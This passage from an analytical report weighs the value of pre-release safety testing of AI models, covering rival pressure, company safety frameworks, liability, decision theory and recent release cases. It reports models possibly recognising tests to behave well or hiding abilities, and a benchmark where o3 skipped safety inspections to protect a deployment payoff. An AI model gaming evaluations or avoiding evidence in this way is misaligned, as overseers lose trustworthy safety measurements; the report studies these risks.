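| 100% | Restrict | 20.5 | 8.8 |
| 75% | Restrict | 25.5 | 13.8 |
| 45% | Either | 31.5 | 19.8 |
| 30% | Release | 19.5 | 7.8 |
| 10% | Release | 3.5 | −8.2 |
| 5% | Release | 0 | −11.7 |

As rivals catch up, the test at first becomes more valuable, because a dangerous model that it misses does less additional harm. Its value peaks when restriction would prevent 45% of the harm, then falls quickly. After subtracting 11.7 units for running the test and waiting, the test is worthwhile as long as restriction would prevent more than about 20% of the harm. For a developer with a prior of 2%, who would release without a test, EVSI instead falls steadily from 11.1 units, reaching zero when restriction would prevent about 31% of the harm.

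The table assumes that the rival's model is a good substitute for criminals but not for ordinary users, so restricting a safe model still loses 50 units. If the rival's model replaced 70% of the benefit as well as 70% of the harm, the action threshold would stay at 4.8% and the developer would still restrict without a test. EVSI would fall in proportion, to 6.15 units. The loss from delay would also shrink, leaving a net benefit of about 1.2 units. A developer that cites a rival's product as a reason to release should therefore consider what its own users would lose, as well as what criminals could get elsewhere.

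The calculation can also lead to a bad outcome for everyone even when each company does it correctly. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each expects the other four to release. Each can correctly conclude that holding back its own model would prevent little harm, even though they would prevent all of it if all five held back.

### What company policies say about rivals

Two leading developers have written a version of this argument into their safety frameworks, the published policies on which safeguards they will apply as models become more capable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for any model with a "High" capability, such as giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. But it allows OpenAI to reduce the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a model with a High or more serious "Critical" capability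 without comparable protection. OpenAI argues that such a release could greatly increase global risk and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce it.

OpenAI can use this clause only after rigorously confirming what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

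Anthropic has changed its position more. It described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

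Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world could be less safe. It says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still commits to delaying development and release in two situations. If it had clear evidence of a significant lead, it would wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had the lead. If it had strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model could make such an argument, it would delay as long as necessary to match or exceed their overall risk reduction. Both commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed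 up AI progress.

Neither commitment covers the case where a careless rival is close behind, although Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in cases beyond its commitment. Restraint is likely to prevent the least harm when such a rival is close. But a close competitor is not enough reason to skip a test, because the running example shows that a test can be worth running even when a rival would cause most of the harm anyway.

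The two policies also differ in what they require when a company knows little about its competitors. OpenAI's safeguards stay in place until it confirms that a rival has done without them, so its requirements would not change. Anthropic's commitments to delay begin only when it has good evidence about its rivals, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether its scenarios apply. Without that evidence, it is free to choose whether to delay.

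Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive had defended the change by saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. He also asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

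The critics have a point, because a commitment that lapses under competitive pressure gives little protection when it is most needed. Anthropic's defence depends on how much harm its restraint would prevent, and outsiders have no good way to check that.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the policies of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, before Anthropic's revision. They found that several measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let the whole industry weaken its standards over time. If one company released a model with no safeguards, a second could reduce its own to slightly more than none, and a third could compare itself with the second. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should slow this decline, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met.

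Weaker company policies can also affect the law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's law allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, so a company that makes fewer commitments can be fined for fewer violations.

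### What a test is worth to the developer and to the public

Even without a close rival, a developer may value a test much less than the public does, because most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. Suppose the developer in the example bears only 100 units of the harm, a tenth of the total, but the whole loss of 50 units from restricting a safe model. Its expected loss is then 10 units if it releases the model and 45 if it restricts it, so it would release without testing.

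The test would reduce the developer's expected loss to 2% × 100 + 9% × 50 = 6.5, so the developer values it at 3.5 units. That is more than the 2 units needed to run the test, but much less than the 11.7 units needed to run it and delay the release. The test would be worthwhile for the developer if it delayed the release by no more than about four days, but not if it took four weeks.

An untested release has an expected loss of 100 units for the public. The test reduces this to 24.5, saving 75.5 units, or 63.8 after subtracting the test's costs. Only 20.5 of the 75.5 units come from the information itself. The other 55 come from preventing a release that the public would have refused on the existing evidence. A regulator could save those 55 units without a test by ordering the developer to restrict the model. If nobody can give that order, 75.5 is the better measure of what the test would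 achieve.

The developer's figure of 3.5 units is the same as in the earlier table for a restriction that would prevent only 10% of the harm, because in both cases the developer counts 100 units of harm instead of 1,000. But it is reasonable to give a test less weight because the harm would happen anyway, and not because the harm would fall on other people.

### Shorter tests and slower releases

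A developer worried about rivals may shorten a test instead of skipping it. In the example, if the weekly loss doubled to 6 units, a one-week test would need a sensitivity of about 65.4%, down from 72.7%, to beat the four-week test. A developer that bears only a tenth of the harm has even less reason to choose the longer test, because each percentage point of sensitivity is worth 0.1 units to it.

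Short tests are easier to find than evidence that competition caused them. Apollo Research had a three-day deadline with GPT-6 Astra, and outside evaluators had a single week with two Claude models. Competition may have contributed to both time limits, but neither case proves that it did.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was releasing better models more often than ever, and therefore needed automated tests that could keep up. Every model its framework covers goes through these tests. OpenAI uses slower work, such as laboratory studies and attacks by human experts, to check the automated tests periodically, and can also do this work when its safety advisers want more evidence. This is a sensible way to save time if the automated tests rarely miss a dangerous model, but the slower checks have to be frequent enough to show whether that is true.

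Testing less often can improve the evidence. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to as much as six. According to the changelog in Anthropic's policy, the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones and better methods.

Developers can also slow down without waiting for their rivals. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might have Critical hacking ability, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from rewards, was still on hold. OpenAI also paused some testing of Astra while moving it to more secure systems. It wrote that the new security standards had caused "great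 cost and delays" to its research. The company may have been more willing to accept them because a model that gets out of control during training can damage the developer's own systems, so less of the harm falls on outsiders.

### Four ways to change the incentive

Liability would make the developer bear more of the harm it causes, and it need not bear all of it for testing to be worthwhile. In the example, the developer would run the four-week test if it bore more than about 20% of the harm. If competition had raised the loss from delay to 6 units a week, it would run the test only if it bore between about 32% and 95% of the harm. It would release the model without testing if its share were smaller, and restrict it without testing if its share were larger. But liability can't make a company pay more than it can afford. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of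 thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's maximum fine for a single violation is less than a hundred-thousandth of that dollar amount.

Mandatory testing can benefit the public even when the developer doesn't want to test. If a developer bears a tenth of the harm, requiring the four-week test would leave it 8.2 units worse off than releasing untested, but would leave the public 63.8 units better off. That developer would restrict its model if the test flagged it. A developer that bore less than about 5.6% of the harm would release a flagged model anyway, so a regulator would also need the power to stop the release.

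The regulator would have to specify how good the test must be. Otherwise, the developer could run a one-week test that never flags anything and then release the model, which would delay the release without protecting the public. The developer would lose 4.7 units this way, but it would prefer that to the useful four-week test, which would leave it 8.2 units worse off than an untested release.

Sharing results can increase the value of a test by changing what rivals do. Suppose a developer expects its restraint to prevent only 5% of the harm, so the test is worth nothing to it. If a shared warning would persuade rivals with similar models to hold back too, restraint could prevent nearly all the harm, and the test would again be worth about 20.5 units. Sharing can also save money when one result applies to several models, but each developer then has a reason to let another pay for the test.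 In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting to support collective action.

If all the main developers held back their models for the same four weeks, each would lose less by waiting, because customers could not switch to a rival's new model. In the example, reducing the weekly loss from 6 units to 3 would raise the test's net benefit from −0.94 to 8.78. A joint delay could also prevent more harm during those weeks than one developer waiting alone. But it would do little if a capable developer stayed outside the agreement.

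OpenAI has been moving towards such an agreement. In September, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that Altman, the company's chief executive, had suggested a coordinated safety plan might be coming. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman set out a starting point for common standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Under the proposal, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time their models reached an agreed threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (ai-today.org, 2026). The proposal does not yet specify the threshold for the first check or how a developer would pass it. Without those details, a developer could meet the standard with a test that almost never stops a release. In *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, The Information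 doubted that the leading developers would find it easy to agree.

### When knowing creates duties

The proof that free information can't make a decision-maker worse off assumes that running the test does not change the losses. Laws and company policies can make this assumption false by imposing duties that depend on what a developer knows.

Suppose a developer whose model is flagged must report the result and make repairs, at a cost of 25 units. The test flags 17% of models, so the expected cost of this duty is 4.25 units. The developer that bears a tenth of the harm values the test at only 3.5 units, so it would refuse the test even if it were free and caused no delay. The public would still want the test, but a duty meant to protect people would discourage the developer from running it.

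Some duties are much more burdensome. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development of a model that reaches a Critical capability until it has specified adequate safeguards, so finding such a capability may stop a valuable project. OpenAI still published its early evidence about Astra. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level, it also began using software tools to monitor all internal use of the model.

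A regulator can reduce the incentive to avoid testing by, for example, treating an untested model as if a test had flagged it. OpenAI's framework does something similar when a model may be hiding its abilities. Evaluators must either find a way around the problem or use a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do, so uncertainty does not count in the model's favour.

People sometimes avoid information even when no law is involved. Tafveez cites experiments in which one person divides money with another. Some participants used uncertainty about how their choice would affect the other person as an excuse to be selfish while appearing fair. Other researchers have linked deliberate ignorance to protecting one's self-image and avoiding unwelcome emotions or obligations.

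### Whether AI models pay for safety evidence

The SAFE benchmark, Tafveez's September 2026 experiment with imaginary deployments, also tested whether AI models avoid evidence for similar reasons. Its 900 scenarios covered every combination of field (healthcare, financial fraud, content moderation, cybersecurity or drug discovery), probability of a problem, severity, cost of inspection and way of presenting the evidence. Each model made each decision five times.

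In four conditions, inspecting the evidence deducted 0, 10, 30 or 60 points, and a successful deployment earned 100. In a fifth, asking for the evidence could trigger a mandatory review and the cancellation of the project. Models that inspected the evidence saw a finding, then chose to halt the deployment, proceed, or fix part of the problem.

Another experiment with 50 scenarios separated the cost of inspecting from the duties that might follow. The table shows how often the models inspected.

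| Condition | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, with a report on offer | 96% | 72% | 68% | 48% |
| Free, no duty | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Free, with a duty to fix problems and possible delay or cancellation | 100% | 90% | 100% | 40% |
| Fee of 60 points, no duty | 72% | 32% | 33% | 18% |

The fee discouraged inspection much more than the duty did, and some of this was good judgement. If every problem caused a failed deployment, inspecting would be worth the 60-point fee only when the chance of a problem was at least 40%, so a model was right to skip the inspection at 10%. Skipping it at 70% would usually be a mistake if the problem was serious.

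Only o3 was much less willing to inspect when the result came with a duty. When Tafveez kept the duty but removed the threat of delay or cancellation, o3's inspection rate rose from 40% to 86%. Tafveez concludes that the models were mostly protecting the payoff from deployment rather than avoiding responsibility. This distinction is less clear for a company, because real duties to report and repair cost money. The developer in the example also avoids the test because of what the duty would cost it.

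Mentioning a duty sometimes had the opposite effect. With a fee of 60 points, adding a duty and possible cancellation raised the inspection rate from 33% to 55% for GPT-5.5 and from 72% to 96% for Opus. Tafveez suggests that the wording made inspection seem like normal procedure rather than an optional expense, but the experiment did not test this explanation separately.

None of the models' explanations for skipping an inspection were classified as deliberate ignorance, but this is weak evidence that the models weren't deliberately avoiding information. The scoring rules counted any explanation that compared costs and benefits as expected-value reasoning, and models do not always mention what influenced them. Presenting scattered records as a report that the model could look for changed 48% to 80% of selected decisions, but only 20% to 68% of the new explanations mentioned the change in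 presentation.

Models that looked for evidence most often were not always the most cautious afterwards. Opus halted 53% of the deployments it inspected, compared with 74% for Sonnet, partly because Opus usually went ahead when the problem was negligible, as it should have. In cases that called for a halt, the models halted at least 88% of the time. About nine in ten of the partial fixes that GPT-5.5 and o3 proposed acknowledged the problem without giving a concrete way to solve it.

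SAFE told the models that evidence might exist and what it would cost to see it. It does not measure whether a model would identify missing evidence and ask for a test nobody had offered, which a developer also needs to know if it puts a model in charge of releases.

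## What to do when the probabilities and losses are disputed

The calculations so far have assumed that the probability of danger and the two losses are known. For a real model these numbers are often guesses, and people who have seen the same evidence can guess very differently. A developer's safety team might put the probability that a model is dangerous at 15% while its product team puts it at 2%. The teams don't always have to settle this before deciding whether to test again.

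### Agreeing to test while disagreeing about the risk

With the losses in the running example, the product team would release the model now and the safety team would restrict it. The test in that example is worth 11.1 units to the product team, because a flag could stop a harmful release, and 8.3 units to the safety team, because a clear result could end a needless restriction.

By both teams' estimates, the loss from running a four-week version and waiting for it would exceed the benefit. If a one-week version had the same error rates, that loss would be about 4.6 units by the product team's estimates and 4.3 by the safety team's. The net benefits would be 6.5 and 4.0 units respectively, so both teams should want the one-week version.

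They would also agree about what to do afterwards. If the evaluation flagged the model, the product team would put the probability of danger at 14% and the safety team at 59%, and both would restrict it. If the evaluation did not flag the model, those probabilities would be 0.5% and 3.8%, and both would release it. They would still disagree about the risk, but the disagreement would no longer affect this decision. The same is true of any two people whose priors lie within the testing band.

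A one-week test may well be less accurate. The safety team would want it only if its sensitivity was above about 77%, because the team would be releasing a model based on a clear result. The product team would accept a sensitivity of 48%.

Disagreement about the test itself is harder to resolve. If the safety team suspected that the model could recognise the test, and put the test's sensitivity at 60%, it would still estimate a 7.3% probability of danger after a clear result, and would still want to restrict the model. Each team should write down in advance what it would do after each result. If either team would do the same thing whatever the result, this test can't settle the disagreement, and they should look for another.

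### Reporting a range

A report on a test's value is more useful if it shows how that value changes with the disputed inputs instead of giving a single figure. The table gives the expected net benefit of the one-week test for four priors and three estimates of the loss from releasing a dangerous model.

| Prior probability of danger | Loss of 500 | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
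| 2% | −1.5 | 6.5 | 22.5 |
| 5% | 10.7 | 28.2 | 18.2 |
| 10% | 26.1 | 16.1 | −2.0 |
| 15% | 19.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 |

The test is worth running in nine of the twelve cases in the table. In the two cases at −2.0, the developer would restrict the model whatever the result, so it would lose only what it spent on the test. It is better to vary the inputs together than one at a time, because doubling the loss from 1,000 to 2,000 more than triples the test's net benefit at a prior of 2% but makes the test useless at 10%.

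Break-even points are often the most helpful thing to report. At a prior of 10%, the one-week test is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model would cause a loss of between about 112 and 1,800 units. Someone who thinks the loss is 200 and someone who thinks it is 1,500 don't need to settle their disagreement to decide whether to test.

The same exercise shows which inputs need more work. With a prior of 10% and a loss of 1,000, the test's sensitivity has to be above about 64%. If the only evidence is that the test caught eight of ten known dangerous models, its true sensitivity could easily be above or below that threshold. The developer would probably learn more from trying the test on more known cases than from discussing the prior further.

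Averaging disputed probabilities can give a misleading value for a test. The average of 2% and 15% is 8.5%, and at that prior the test's EVSI is 24.2 units, more than twice what the test is worth to either team under its own prior. Neither team believes 8.5%, so the 24.2 figure is correct only if both have agreed to act on the average.

### Why higher stakes can make a test worthless

A test can become less valuable when the possible harm is greater. Suppose releasing a dangerous model would lose 100,000 units instead of 1,000, and the prior is still 10%. The action threshold falls from 4.8% to 0.05%. An all-clear result lowers the probability of danger only to 2.4%, which is still above the new threshold, so the developer should restrict the model whatever the result, and EVSI is zero.

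EVPI is still 45 units. Without a test, the developer would restrict the model, so the only possible mistake is withholding a safe one. That mistake loses 50 units no matter how much harm a dangerous model would do, so no test can be worth more than 50 units to a developer that would otherwise restrict.

Only a much stronger test could be useful here. With a specificity of 90%, it would need a sensitivity above 99.6%. The likelihood ratio for a clear result would have to be 0.0045 or lower, compared with 0.45 before. To distinguish a model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts from one with an acceptable rate of 0.5%, about 1,070 clean independent trials would be enough, compared with 159 in the original example. The number of trials grows much more slowly than the stakes because each clean trial multiplies the odds by the same factor.

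That is encouraging only if the test has no blind spots. If one in 200 dangerous models could recognise the test and behave well throughout, the likelihood ratio of a clear result could not fall below 0.005, however many trials the developer ran. At these stakes, even a small chance that the model is gaming the test rules out release on the test's evidence alone. The developer should then restrict the model or find another kind of evidence.

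High stakes do justify testing when the prior is very low. With a loss of 100,000, testing is worthwhile at priors from about 0.006% to 0.22%, instead of 0.6% to 18.4%. At a prior of 0.1%, the ordinary test is worth 25 units. Raising the stakes therefore shifts the range worth testing towards models that already look very safe.

### Losses treated as unlimited

Some people think that human extinction, or a permanent loss of control over AI, is so bad that no finite number can represent it. If the loss is infinite, any probability of danger above zero makes the expected loss from release infinite. A test that can miss a dangerous model would then be worthless.

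A decision-maker can reach the same position without infinite losses. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) describes rules that give infinite weight to the worst outcome of a gamble. A person following such a rule would still prefer a smaller chance of disaster, other things being equal. But the worst outcome of release is a loss of 1,000 and the worst outcome of restriction is a loss of 50, so they would restrict any model with the slightest chance of being dangerous.

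Few people could consistently treat a catastrophe as an infinite loss, since they would have to withhold almost every model, including quite weak ones. Assigning infinite losses also fails to settle the choice if restricting a model carries any chance of catastrophe, for instance because the model would have helped to prevent one. Release and restriction then both have an infinite expected loss, so expected loss can't rank them.

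A developer may not need to decide whether the loss is infinite. At a prior of 10%, anyone who puts the loss above 2,025 units should restrict the model even after a clear result from the example's test. People who think the loss is 5,000, a billion or infinity therefore give the same advice about that test, and would disagree only about a much stronger one.

### What the theorem about free evidence assumes

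Disputed numbers are not the only difficulty. The whole method rests on I. J. Good's theorem that free evidence never lowers expected utility, and philosophers have found exceptions to it. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, sets out the conditions in detail. The main premises are:

1. The evidence is free.
2. The decision-maker has one definite probability for each possibility.
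3. The evidence is true, and exactly one of the possible results will come up.
4. The decision-maker updates on the result by the standard rule, as the developer in the example does.
5. The decision-maker always chooses the act with the highest expected utility.
6. Looking changes neither the facts nor what is at stake.

The theorem is about averages, so true evidence can still do harm in a particular case. In Pettigrew's example, someone thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 in any weather. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so they would stay in. If they learn that it is either sunny or windy, they go out, because the average rises to 10. But if it is windy, they get 6 instead of 8. The release test in this report's example also leads to a worse outcome when it clears a dangerous model.

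Some of the premises are easy to relax. If the evidence has a price, the decision-maker can subtract it, as the developer does when calculating the expected net benefit. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends the result to people who are unsure what they have observed.

The third premise matters more than it seems to. Pettigrew imagines a handkerchief that is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. Its owner says "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. Both statements are true when made, but a listener who takes either at face value will raise the probability of teal from a third to a half. The listener will then accept a bet that wins 3 units on teal and loses 2 otherwise, although on the original probabilities it loses a third of a unit on average.

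Something similar could happen to people who rely on a company's safety reports. If the company always reports a true finding that fits with its model being safe, a reader who forgets how the finding was chosen will become more confident every time. To check for this mistake, a reader can average the possible posteriors before a test, weighting each by the probability of its result. The average should equal the prior. In the running example, 17% × 47% + 83% × 2.4% comes to 10%, which is the prior. If every possible report would be reassuring, the reader is interpreting at least one of them wrongly.

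*Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, gives an example in which the problem arises without a selective speaker. Someone glances at a clock with 60 unmarked positions and can narrow the hand down only to three neighbouring ones. If the hand is at an odd number, two of the three are even, so the person bets on even and loses. The reverse happens if the hand is at an even number, so the person would do better not to look. Ahmed and Salow argue that the example still works if the glance makes the middle position seem the most likely, as long as each outer position keeps a probability above 25% and the bets are priced correctly.

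### When probabilities are ranges

Someone who can't defend a single prior may use a range, such as 2% to 15%. A cautious developer could then choose the act whose highest expected loss across the range is smallest. Without a test, that act is restriction, with a highest expected loss of 49 units. Acting on the result of the example's test reduces the highest expected loss to 34.25 units. A wide range of priors is therefore not by itself a reason to avoid testing.

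Evidence can cause problems when it makes a probability vaguer. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld showed in 2008 that people who use ranges of probabilities may pay to avoid free evidence, and Grünwald and Halpern had already argued in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that such people are sometimes better off ignoring information. Bradley and Steele give a clear example in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2016). Ten black and ten white marbles are divided between two urns, ten to each, but the mix in each urn is unknown. A coin toss picks an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1.

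Before the bettor learns which urn the coin picked, the probability of black is exactly 50% and the bet is worth 1 on average. Afterward, the probability could be anything from 0 to 100%, because nobody knows what is in that urn. A bettor who guards against the worst case would then refuse the bet and get nothing, so that bettor should pay up to 1 not to be told which urn was picked.

A developer could face the same problem. Suppose the prior is 3%, so release has an expected loss of 30 and is better than restriction. Suppose also that half of all models like this one recognise tests, but nobody knows whether those are the more dangerous half. If the developer learns which half its model is in, the probability of danger widens from 3% to a range of 0 to 6%, whatever the answer. A developer guarding against the worst case would then restrict the model, which has an expected loss of 48.5 under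 the original prior. That is 18.5 units more than release, so the developer should accept a loss of up to 18.5 units to avoid learning whether its model recognises tests.

Bradley and Steele respond by using a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if some other option is better under every probability in the range. This rule permits paying to avoid evidence but never requires it, which removes the worst of the paradox. However, it leaves the developer with two acceptable options and no way to choose between them, so it does little to help with a release decision.

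### When people weigh risk differently

The fifth premise rules out a common attitude to risk. Many people would take $1 million for certain over a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No one who maximises expected utility can have both preferences.

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that allows for cautious preferences. As Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) explain in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, the calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each improvement in turn. Ordinary expected utility multiplies each improvement by the probability of doing at least that well. Buchak's theory multiplies it by a function of that probability. A standard choice for a cautious person is the square of the probability.

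For the developer with a prior of 10%, restricting without a test has a value of

−50 + 0.1² × 50 = −49.5.

Following the test leads to a loss of 1,000 with probability 2%, a loss of 50 with probability 9%, and otherwise no loss, so its value is

−1,000 + 0.98² × 950 + 0.89² × 50 = −48.0.

The test is therefore worth only 1.5 units to this developer, instead of 20.5. At a prior of 10.4%, the developer should refuse the test even if it is free. The developer would want to release the model after a clear result, but before testing, it considers that plan slightly worse than restricting the model without a test.

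Buchak's explanation, in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), is that evidence can be misleading, and the chance of better guidance does not always make up for that risk. Campbell-Moore and Salow also cite Peter Wakker's proof that the problem affects every theory that allows preferences like those above, not only Buchak's, if people choose whatever looks best at each stage.

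One reply is that such preferences are irrational, because a bookmaker could charge these people for keeping information from them. Some philosophers answer that there are no such bookmakers, a response Ahmed and Salow report without endorsing. A more useful reply is to drop the assumption about how people choose. Someone who can fix a plan in advance and stick to it has no reason to avoid evidence, because one of the available plans is to ignore it. Ahmed and Salow defend a similar principle, that a rational person will make an act depend on the answer to a question whenever they can do so freely.

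A developer can follow this advice by committing, before a test, to what it will do after each result. That would protect both the cautious developer here and the one with the vague probabilities. But a written plan gives no protection if the developer reconsiders everything once it has the result.

The size of the effect probably matters more than the paradox. Most real tests cost more than 1.5 units, so two people who agree on every probability and loss may still disagree about a test because one is more cautious. Anyone reporting a test's value should state what attitude to risk they assumed.

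### When looking changes the situation

Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone who must choose between a black box and a white box, and who can first look out of the window to see if it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected the person to look, and $2 in the white box if she did not. Someone who thinks both predictions equally likely can take the white box without looking and expect $1. Whatever the weather, looking would convince them that the predictor had expected it, so they would take the black box, which on their original beliefs is worth only 50 cents.

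Pruss (2026), in *Extending Good's Theorem to experiments and not just observations*, points out that Good's proof covers learning a fact that already exists, whereas an experiment makes something happen. Starting a car to read the fuel gauge, for example, uses some of the fuel. Pruss extends the theorem to experiments by assuming, among other things, that running one without learning the result would leave the value of every option unchanged. But he is not sure what to do when nobody can run the experiment without observing it.

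Testing an AI model often changes the risks it is meant to measure. A test of hacking ability may let a model break into real systems, and publishing a test may help later models recognise it. Rivals might also take news of a test as a sign that a powerful model is coming and rush to release their own.

The usual answer is to subtract the expected harm from these reactions from the value of the evidence. In the running example, the four-week test has an expected net benefit of 8.78 units, so the developer should still run it unless it expects the reactions to do more than 8.78 units of harm. The method still works, but the claim that free evidence is always worth having then applies to far fewer cases, because very little evidence is free once these reactions are counted.

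### The case against using the method for AI

Even with all these repairs, someone could still think that value-of-information analysis is the wrong tool for release decisions. The most serious worry is that it can value a test only by its effect on possibilities somebody has listed, which leaves out harms nobody has thought of. OpenAI built its test for attacks on outside systems after its models had broken into one. Before the break-in, the danger might not have appeared in anyone's calculation.

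A developer can quantify this gap. Suppose it adds a 2% chance that the model is dangerous in some unlisted way, which the test can't detect except by accident. The test's EVSI falls from 20.5 units to 1.6, because finding no danger is now much less reassuring. A more open-ended test that also caught half of the unlisted dangers would be worth 9.6. The 2% is a guess, but leaving out unknown harms amounts to guessing zero, which is surely worse. The calculation also gives a reason to fund exploratory work, such as letting skilled testers try whatever they like.

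People can also choose the numbers to justify a decision they have already made. In the example, the four-week test is worthwhile only for priors between about 2.2% and 13.7%. A company that wants to launch can say the prior is 2%, and few outsiders could prove it wrong. Firms have strong reasons to do this when other people would bear most of the harm.

Disputed probabilities and losses are a real weakness of an explicit calculation, but the alternative is usually a statement that further testing was not warranted, with no numbers. With a calculation, critics can ask where a 2% prior probability of danger came from and whether 3% would have changed the answer. They can also compare a company's estimates with what happened. A company that gives each of fifty models a 2% probability of being dangerous should expect about one of them to be dangerous, and if five are, its estimates were almost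 certainly too low. These checks work only if the company records its numbers before it sees the results.

The strongest practical objection is that fixed requirements are easier to enforce. A regulator can check whether a company ran a particular test for four weeks, but not whether it sincerely believed in a prior of 2%, and a court would have trouble punishing the company for an honest mistake. Fixed rules also spare safety staff from having to win the same argument before every launch.

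A fixed rule also depends on a value judgment, even if nobody has stated it. With the error rates and delays in the example, requiring the four-week test for models with a 2% prior probability of being dangerous makes sense only if releasing a dangerous model is at least 22 times as bad as restricting a safe one. Extending the rule to models with a 0.5% prior makes sense only if it is at least about 89 times as bad. A regulator that exempts small models is implicitly judging that, for them, a dangerous release is not bad enough by comparison to justify the test.

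It is probably best for regulators to use the calculation when they write the rules, and for companies to follow them. A regulator could work out which tests are worthwhile for a whole class of models, publish its assumptions, and require those tests until the evidence changes. Some companies would run tests that were not worthwhile for their particular model, but that seems acceptable because a company couldn't avoid the rule by adjusting its own prior.

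### Precaution in EU law

European regulators have a further reason to act while the probabilities and losses are disputed. The precautionary principle allows them to take measures against a serious risk before the science is complete. The EU treaties make the principle a basis of environmental policy, and the EU's courts have also applied it to public health. Mougan and colleagues treat the principle as a reason to continue evaluating AI models.

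The principle supports restriction more directly than it supports testing. In the running example, a regulator that restricts a model with a 10% probability of being dangerous is already taking precautions, since the model is probably safe. Whether to run another test still depends on whether the result could lead the regulator to lift the restriction.

EU guidance on precaution shares some features with value-of-information analysis. In 2000 the European Commission said that precautionary measures should be proportionate, take account of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and be open to review as new evidence comes in. Two years later, in a case about antibiotics in animal feed, an EU court held that a purely hypothetical risk is not enough to justify a precautionary measure. A restriction that is open to review is more useful if somebody is looking for the evidence that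 could change it, and calculating EVSI helps identify that evidence.

Regulators can also express precaution through the action threshold. Suppose a regulator will allow release only if the probability of danger is below 1%. This implies that releasing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as restricting a safe one. A single clear result from the example's test could then justify release only if the prior was below about 4.3%. A model with a prior of 10% would need a stronger test, or a second clear result that came soon enough to leave some benefit from releasing it. Unless the regulator publishes its threshold, developers can't work out which tests could meet it or tell when they have tested enough.

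## Release decisions examined by this criterion

In five recent cases, OpenAI or Anthropic delayed, restricted, changed or dropped a model because of what tests had found or could not yet rule out.

| Model | Main uncertainty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | Had it reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability? | It had, and OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards |
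| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Would it stay within its instructions and report honestly? | It did worse than its predecessor, and OpenAI dropped the release |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, October–November 2026 | Would it refuse dangerous biology requests? | One variant rarely did, and OpenAI changed it before release |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | How much would its hacking ability help attackers? | Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations |
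| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | How dangerous could someone make it by retraining it? | OpenAI released it about three weeks late, after more tests |

The companies' public accounts of these decisions include no probability of danger or figures for the losses, so outsiders can't calculate what any of the tests was worth. They can still ask which results could have changed each decision and what the company gave up by waiting.

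### GPT-6 Astra and a capability that OpenAI could not rule out

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would test the model further, tighten security and slow development until it had the right safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if, without human guidance, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system from start to finish, given only a general goal.

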